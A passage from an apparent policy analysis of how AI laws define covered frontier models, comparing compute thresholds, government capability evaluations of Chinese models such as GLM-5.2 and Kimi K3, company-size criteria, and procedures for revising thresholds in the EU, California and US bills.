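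Tools raise the same difficulty without adding any training compute, which is another of the three problems Epoch AI describes. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's Claude models access to programming tools and databases and makes them much better at software work.

### Learning from a stronger model

The remaining problem Epoch AI identifies is that the usual totals leave out some of the compute developers use, such as the compute used to train the parent of a distilled model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its parent's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the parent's training compute.

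On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress depends on distillation. If the agencies are right, compute still explains much of what these models can do, but American developers used a good part of that compute, and Chinese developers' totals don't include it.

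For all these reasons, a developer can reach high capability while staying below a compute threshold.

### The Chinese models of 2026

Chinese developers provide a natural test of compute as a proxy for capability. American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, so they have had to get more out of less compute regardless of any AI law. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Neither model has a reliable public compute figure, but both were apparently trained with less than 10^26 operations, since Epoch AI estimated in October that no released Chinese model had reached that level.

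The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks after the model's release. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it rented. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It switched off the external filters that block dangerous requests to the American models, so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

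To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives every model an ability level and every task a difficulty level, and the probability of success depends on the gap between them:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A statistical program finds the levels that best fit all the results together. For the overall ranking, those results came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI then rescales the levels so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91 percent chance.

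GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, such as finding ways to break into software, it performed similarly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The individual percentage scores vary much more than these averages suggest.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
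|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
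| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 | Not tested | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

Nearly every model gets nearly everything right on the science and mathematics tests, so these tests can no longer distinguish between strong models. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has never published it, so no developer could have trained on its answers. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on PortBench. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

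The only assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have published is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same round of tests. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of break-in, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without human help.

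Other estimates of the Chinese lag mostly fall between four and eight months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On cyber tasks alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro level with closed models released four to seven months before them. Epoch AI calculates an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind. He noted that its published scores came from runs at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of American models.

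A gap measured in points can give a very different impression. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (Business Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on the LiveBench benchmark. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware added that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and find American models harder to distill. If the lag does grow, that would suggest that compute still matters a great deal, whether developers use their own or benefit from other developers' compute through distillation.

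Compute remains a reasonable guide to who will reach a new level of ability first, but it is a much worse guide to who will have that ability six months later. Epoch AI has found that every model to set a new record on its index since 2023 was American, and American developers generally have more compute. But GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 on the index, more than five points above Grok 4, even though Grok 4 is probably above the American threshold and GLM-5.2 is probably below it.

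### Dangerous models left out and harmless models caught

A threshold can wrongly exclude a model that is dangerous enough to concern the legislature, or wrongly include one that poses no unusual danger. Raising the threshold generally leads to more wrongly excluded models, and lowering it leads to more wrongly included ones.

Suppose a legislature wants to cover every model that scores at least 146 on Epoch AI's index, an arbitrary level that five of the ten models in the earlier table reach.

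| Threshold | Correctly included | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 × 10^24 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

No threshold separates the two groups. The lowest one includes all five capable models, but it also includes the other five. The sample is small and leaves out most of the strongest American models because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for them. Many of those probably combine high compute with high scores, and adding them would improve the results for the higher thresholds. Another limitation is that the index measures general ability, not danger. Hooker notes that two models trained with equal compute can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training.

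How much harm each error does depends on what the law requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the only duty is to register a model with the government, wrongly including one means some unnecessary paperwork. A rule that restricted how developers could release a model would do more harm when it covered the wrong one, and would need a more careful weighing of harms and benefits. Hooker gives the 10^23 threshold for biological models in the revoked American executive order as an example of probable overinclusion. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold but did not appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models.

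Wrongly excluding a model can do more harm than wrongly including one, because nobody has to look for the danger. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. Its successor, GLM-5.3, uses the same base model with further training, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai was concerned enough about the new model's hacking ability to hold back its weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. If GLM-5.3 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, no American frontier law applied to it, and Z.ai could have skipped the evaluation without breaking any of those laws.

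### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of danger but argue that it is good enough for choosing which models to test. In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* described a two-stage system in which the government would require tests for every model above a compute threshold and restrict only those found to be dangerous. Without a threshold, thousands of models that almost certainly pose no serious risk would also need expensive tests, which small companies could not afford. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI also thinks compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny.

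This is a good answer to the problem of wrongly included models if the second stage exists. The EU has one, since a developer there can rebut the presumption, but SB 53 does not. The defenders can still argue that California's duties are mostly to publish and report, the kind that Heim and Koessler thought a crude measure could justify.

The reply does not work for wrongly excluded models, because they never reach the second-stage test. Transformer's article conceded that a compute filter would miss some dangerous models, and said that the article was about the first appearance of dangerous abilities, not their later spread to smaller models. The filter still works fairly well for first appearances. If the leading American models are above the threshold, governments can learn what a new level of ability makes possible some months before models with less compute reach it. But that warning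 does not oblige the developers of those later models to test them or report accidents.

A government can examine some of these models anyway. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without a compute threshold because Z.ai had published the weights. But anyone with enough hardware could have been running the model for three weeks by the time CAISI finished its assessment.

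## Capability tests, rankings and company size as criteria

Legislators who doubt that compute is a good criterion can test the model itself, count its users, compare it with rival models or look at the company that made it. Bommasani and colleagues compare such criteria by when the answer becomes available, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but it can't test a model before it exists or count users before release. A law that relies on either of these measures can't sensibly regulate how a developer chooses its training data, because the developer learns that the law applies only after training. To show why outside checks matter, Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier AI rules in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether the rules covered them and many did nothing.

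### The EU's criteria for models below 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as systemically risky even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the criteria it may consider under Annex XIII of the AI Act include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the estimated cost, time and energy of training, and the results of benchmarks and other capability tests. The Commission may also consider how widely businesses and consumers in the EU use the model, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the compute threshold.

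Annex XIII has no scoring system, so a developer can't use it to work out whether its model qualifies, the way it can with a FLOP threshold. It can only guess whether the Commission will designate the model. A designation settles the question unless the developer contests it.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose pre-training may have taken just under 10^25 FLOP, could be such a case. Its parameter count is public, and British and American government testers have measured its hacking ability. The Commission could gather much of the evidence for designation without any information from Moonshot.

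Counting the model's users would be harder. Moonshot knows which businesses have registered for its own service, but others can download the weights and run the model on their own servers without registering. A count of registered users therefore understates the use of open-weight models. The EU also uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify very large online platforms, but those platforms can count their visitors.

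### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a capability criterion and has no compute threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

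The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The order is not entirely clear about what the NSA Director decides. Its wording most naturally refers to setting the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), interprets it as also giving the Director the final decision on each model. In that case, the same official would set and apply the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and government agencies keep the final decision.

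A developer knows the test concerns hacking and can run public hacking benchmarks on its own model, but it doesn't know which tasks the NSA uses or what result makes a model covered. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins warned that the threshold may never become public and advised developers to ask the government about their models. But officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer cannot use it to demand an answer in court.

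A developer that asks about several models can learn something about the threshold. Suppose officials tell it that a model scoring 40 percent on ExploitBench is not covered and that its successor, scoring 55 percent, is. The developer can infer that the threshold lies between the two models' abilities. It still can't reliably predict the result for a third model, because the classified test may include quite different tasks from ExploitBench and officials may have changed the threshold.

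Foreign developers have more reason not to ask. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that giving a model to an American intelligence agency may raise national security concerns in the developer's own country.

The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, since developers could train their models on published ones, but it could still publish a threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export-control rules have long included public technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy suggests a public compute or capability screen, so that developers would know whether to expect a review while the detailed tests stayed secret.

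### What followed in August 2026

The White House completed the scheme by its 1 August deadline and discussed it with selected companies three days later. It did not plan to publish the text, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). The text was still secret in October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on efforts to get answers from the administration. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved which models the scheme covers.

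Most public information about the scheme's coverage comes from anonymous sources. Ramkumar (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the scheme covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. Ramkumar's sources said that developers and the White House could interpret that term differently. They expected the scheme to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought it might not cover Meta and SpaceX. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

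The exemption for open-weight models makes many cases easy to decide, regardless of the models' capability. Kimi K3 is outside the scheme even though it once completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help. The difficult cases are closed models slightly less capable than the best. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies the White House had not briefed could face a complicated choice about opting in. An unbriefed start-up with a strong closed model would have to decide whether to join without having seen the scheme's terms.

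A developer that is confident its model is not covered may still face government restrictions. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them for 19 days, according to De Mooy. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites both events as evidence that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Both happened before the scheme was complete, so they are weak evidence of how officials apply it, but they give developers a strong reason to cooperate.

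The administration then added an accord that covers only the companies that sign it. This makes clear who is covered, but a company can stay out by not signing. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to safety controls, audits and outside evaluations on 29 September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that the six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

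In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA review mandatory for covered models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that the government could extend once by another 30 days. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release its model. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models, and a developer that misjudged whether its model was covered could break the law.

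### Definitions relative to the best models

"State-of-the-art" and rankings are relative criteria, because a model's status depends on how it compares with other models. China's draft export catalogue uses a ranking along with a parameter count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if it performs "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

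A fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations goes out of date because more and more models will pass it as computing gets cheaper. A relative definition, such as one covering models within a year of the best, avoids this problem because it continues to cover only models near the front. Its disadvantage is that whether the law covers a developer depends on what its competitors do.

One way to apply the one-year definition is to ask whether a model performs at least as well as the best model of a year earlier. Assume that GPT-5's score of 150.0 was the record on Epoch AI's capability index in August 2025, and that the record was a few points lower that April. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores 149.7, would have been a frontier model when it came out in April 2026 but not by that August, even though the model had not changed. It would have fallen short of the August 2025 record by 0.3 points, well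 within the index's margin of error.

How far a model is behind the best ones also depends on the test. GLM-5.2, for example, was close to the best American models in science but far behind them at rewriting programs. Evaluators would have to agree on the tasks, and on whether the state of the art includes models that companies use only internally. If it does, outsiders can't know how far behind a public model is.

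Small differences in wording can also change which models a definition covers. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models. Most estimates put the leading Chinese models four to eight months behind, so they would qualify under a one-year limit but not under this stricter definition. Yet the Center counts DeepSeek and Moonshot among the companies developing frontier models.

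A relative definition is wrong for protecting against a specific danger, because a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers can still do so after a competitor releases a better one. It is better suited to duties meant for the leading companies, such as the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### Regulating large developers

A law can cover companies instead of measuring models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, identified by measures such as annual spending on AI research and development or on compute. They argue that the properties of any one model are a poor basis for regulation because an AI product's abilities increasingly depend on how a company combines several models with other software. Some risks also come from the company's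 conduct, such as how it protects its technical secrets or guards against sabotage by employees. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

Spending is also a practical criterion because a company can forecast it before training any particular model, and a new training method does not change how it is counted. But companies will have to separate the cost of development from other costs, which is difficult when they use the same chips to train new models and serve customers.

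Bommasani and colleagues warn against using ordinary measures of company size. By number of employees, OpenAI and Anthropic may look small, while a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI looks large. Measuring AI spending largely solves that problem. But Bommasani and colleagues also note that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did, and measuring spending does not solve this.

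California's SB 53 uses a general measure, revenue above $500 million in the previous year, but applies it only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, would combine revenue with AI development spending. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes two upper tiers, which count affiliates and look back over 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main additional duties |
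|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual audit, register |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside body to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

Spread over three years, the lower spending requirement is about $333 million a year.

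### A secretive laboratory and a small firm

Size is easy to check when a company publishes accounts, as MiniMax and Z.ai have had to do since listing in Hong Kong. For an unlisted foreign laboratory whose best model clearly exceeds 10^26 operations, an analyst might have to estimate revenue from the laboratory's prices and apparent popularity. If the estimate for last year is $400 million, and the analyst is 90 percent confident that it is right to within a factor of two, the log-normal calculation used earlier for Model X gives about a 30 percent chance that revenue exceeded California's $500 million threshold. If a parent company controls the laboratory, the parent's revenue also counts, and outsiders may not know who the owners are.

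The laboratory's spending is no easier to estimate. Suppose the analyst calculates that it spent $150 million on final training runs over three years. Denain and Wu found that such runs accounted for between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of research computing budgets at three companies. Those shares would put the laboratory's total between about $660 million and $1.6 billion, before salaries. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold falls within that range.

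Company size is easy to agree on but is a poor guide to how capable a company's model is. Suppose a small firm has $20 million in revenue, has spent $200 million on AI and has trained a very capable model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, it would have the basic reporting duties but would not need a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would also be in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. A law that covered only companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI would not apply to it.

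If the firm had used better methods to build an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24 operations, neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would apply. The Commission could still designate the model under Annex XIII, and a capability test could still identify it. A size exemption makes sense when a law requires expensive paperwork that could ruin a start-up. It makes less sense when the law is meant to prevent misuse, because a criminal could also use a small company's model to help with a cyberattack.

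### Conditions joined by "and" or "or"

Legislators can combine criteria by requiring a model to meet all of them, which misses more of the models they want to cover, or any one of them, which wrongly includes more of the others. Suppose two tests each miss 30 percent of the models that a legislature wants to cover and wrongly include 20 percent of the others, and their errors are unrelated. If a model must meet both tests, the law misses 51 percent of the intended models and wrongly includes 4 percent of the others. If meeting either test is enough, it misses 9 percent and wrongly includes 36 percent. The results of real tests are correlated, since rich companies tend to use more compute, so the differences would usually be smaller.

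To be covered by California's SB 1047, a model had to meet both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, critics expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models above 10^26 operations, so the legislature added a requirement that training cost at least $100 million. A model can enter the EU's upper tier either by exceeding 10^25 FLOP or by designation under Annex XIII.

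The next table applies the FRONTIER Act's figures to four invented developers, all of which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It compares the bill's test, which joins the figures with "and", with two alternatives, one that joins them with "or" and one that uses spending alone.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | "And" (the bill) | "Or" | Spending alone |
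|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $30 billion | $40 billion | Very large | Very large | Very large |
| Research start-up with no product | None | $3 billion | Not large | Large | Large |
| Carmaker that trained one model | $60 billion | $0.3 billion | Not large | Very large | Not large |
| Small firm with a very capable model | $20 million | $0.2 billion | Not large | Not large | Not large |

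With "and", the start-up avoids the duties of a large developer even though it has spent $3 billion on AI. With "or", the carmaker has the same duties as the leading AI company. A test based on spending alone gives more sensible results for both, and the $50 million revenue requirement seems to add little, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. None of the three versions puts the small firm in an upper tier. The bill limits the harm from these omissions because every developer in the table would still have the basic reporting duties.

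Whether a law joins its criteria with "and" or "or" also affects how hard it is to enforce when facts are missing. Suppose a developer has a 22 percent chance of exceeding the compute threshold, the same chance as Model X, and a 30 percent chance of exceeding the revenue threshold. If the two are independent, the chance that it meets both conditions is about 7 percent, and the chance that it meets at least one is about 45 percent. If they are closely related, the figures could be as close as 22 and 30 percent. Under an "and" test, a regulator with the burden of proof has to establish both facts, so a developer can defeat the case by successfully concealing either its compute or its accounts, whereas under an "or" test it would have to conceal both.

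## Who may change a threshold, and in which direction

As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models and misses a growing number of dangerous ones. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but worsens the second. It therefore matters who can change the threshold, and whether they can lower it as well as raise it.

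### How many models will cross a fixed threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total computing used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, that gives the lower one three times the weight. They also assumed that 40 percent of this computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to other uses, such as experiments and answering users.

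Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's records of 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 percent of all training compute, and models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size used about 9 percent. Because the size of the largest run was uncertain, they let it vary from roughly 5 to 50 percent of the year's training compute. Their program drew random models in each size band until it had used up the band's compute, then counted the models above each threshold. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

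| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column counts a single year's models, while the other two are running totals. Subtracting each year's total from the next gives about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The number of models near the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year.

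When Kumar and Manning ran their method on 2020 to 2023, every true count fell inside the 90 percent range, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The result for 2024 is more encouraging. The only data they used from that year was the size of its largest model, and the method gave 23 models above 10^25, while Epoch AI had found 24.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers by projecting investment, chip prices and the number of models released each year. Its median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

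Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 fits Epoch AI's count well. Their median for mid-2025 would have been about 34 models, and Epoch AI's list, which ends then, has 33. Their forecast for 10^26 looks too high. Epoch AI put only two models on that list above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 followed in July 2025. A year later, Crowell & Moring still counted only a handful, while the median forecast would have been about 15.

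Missing data may explain part of that gap, since Epoch AI has no compute estimates for most of the strongest American models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers another explanation, that the leading companies were using much of their computing for experiments to find better training methods before committing to very large runs. If so, less than the assumed 40 percent may have gone into training released models.

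The forecasts also don't directly measure a regulator's workload. Kumar and Manning's numbers include models offered only in countries such as China, which EU and American rules might not cover, and leave out models that other companies have modified. A regulator also deals with fewer developers than models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

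### Four ways to change the figure

The four procedures below differ in who acts and in what happens if legislators do nothing. The last row covers the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

| Law or bill | Who starts a change | Who decides | Direction | If legislators do nothing |
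|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | The change takes effect |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology, by recommendation | Legislature and governor | Up or down | The figure stays |
| FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Up only | The increase takes effect |
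| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Secretary of Energy | Congress, by joint resolution | Up or down | The figure stays |

Two hypothetical cases show how much these differences matter. In the first, a developer uses a new method to train a model with a tenth of the threshold compute, and the model can carry out damaging cyberattacks unaided. In the second, computing has become so cheap that ordinary models for bookkeeping and customer service are trained with three times the threshold compute.

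Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act when it no longer reflects "the state of the art". A delegated act changes details of a law under a power which that law gives the Commission, and the EU courts can annul an act that exceeds that power. The Commission consults national experts, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The act takes effect unless either of them blocks it within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The threshold was still the original 10^25 when Crowell & Moring described it in July 2026.

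The Commission could cover the cyberattack model by lowering the threshold to 10^24, but that would also cover many harmless models. It can instead designate that model as systemically risky, without waiting for a delegated act. It could raise the threshold to leave out the bookkeeping models. Until it did, each developer would have to notify the Commission and then either accept the full duties or rebut the presumption. Many such cases could overwhelm the Commission.

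The phrase "the state of the art" leaves open whether the figure should rise or fall. Article 51(3) mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the figure because they make smaller runs more capable, while efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because large runs become cheaper and more common.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and report to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders could verify who is covered. It can recommend a different metric or number, but changing either requires a bill passed by both houses and signed by the governor. A bill passed in 2027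 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028.

During that time the cyberattack model's developer would have no duties under SB 53 for that model, because California, unlike the EU, has no power to designate individual models. Developers of the bookkeeping models would have to publish reports on them. The cost would be modest for small firms, which are exempt from the heavier duties.

California's legislature had considered quicker procedures. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, would have let a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill.

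California's legislators may reopen the question soon. In November 2026, after a separate expert review, Newsom released recommendations for new legislation. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If the standards literally applied to all companies, the compute threshold would be less important. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A change in California would not affect New York or Illinois, which would each have to amend their own laws.

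Under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending figures. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase requires the usual public notice and comment, and takes effect no earlier than 180 days after publication of the final rule.

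This works for the bookkeeping models, but slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so on that trend the largest runs would grow 25-fold between reviews. The Under Secretary can do nothing about the cyberattack model under section 3(f), so Congress would have to amend the statute. If the Under Secretary had raised the threshold to exempt ordinary models, the cyberattack model would be even further below it.

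The bill lets the Under Secretary only raise the thresholds, which fits poorly with its own criteria for setting them. The Under Secretary must set each figure at the level that best covers the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Algorithmic advances will often be a reason to lower a figure. This duty is a weak basis for claiming a power to do so, because the section authorises only increases and the periodic review covers only increases. The Under Secretary could probably cancel an earlier increase, since American administrative law treats repealing a rule as a form of rulemaking, but that could bring the figure no lower than the original 10^26.

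There is still a case for allowing only increases, because small developers can rely on 10^26 as a minimum and an administration can't lower the figure to cover a company it dislikes. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, discussed rulemaking more generally in comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He called it "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in a rival draft from Anthropic, but accepted that people who distrust the executive branch might want less of it. However, the restriction on section 3(f) doesn't stop an administration from raising the figure to free a favoured company from its duties. The company's competitors or the public would then have to persuade a court that the increase violated the criteria.

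Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition in either direction, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, so it is nearly as hard to pass as an ordinary law. The main advantage is that the department would have prepared the text. Until Congress acted, the testing programme would still cover the bookkeeping models but not the cyberattack model. The delay would burden developers more than the same delay in California, because they would have to put ordinary products through government testing instead of only reporting on them.

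Only the EU can address the cyberattack model without new legislation. A delegated act takes three months or more, which is a long time when the compute needed for a given ability can fall to about a seventh in eight months, as the comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 suggests. The power to designate a single model is therefore probably more useful against an efficient and dangerous model than the power to lower the threshold.

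### A threshold tied to the largest run

A law could avoid repeated amendments by defining its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In a version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period, and the law covers every model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute. Using the same factor of ten, they forecast 14 to 16 models a year. A threshold of about a third of the largest run would cover six to eight.

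The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25. That is half the American threshold and five times the EU's upper one. Adopting it in the EU would free the leading Chinese models from the presumption of systemic risk, because Epoch AI estimates that they used at most about 2 × 10^25 operations.

The main weakness of a relative threshold is that a developer can't know whether the law covers its model without knowing how much compute its rivals have used. Model X, the invented model trained with 7.2 × 10^25 operations, would be above a threshold based on Grok 4. But if the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, someone would have trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. The threshold would then be 2.5 × 10^26, and Model X would be well below it. If the company with the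 larger run had kept its compute secret, Model X's developer could not tell which threshold applied. A relative threshold would therefore do badly on the tests that California's Department of Technology has to apply, which favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can check.

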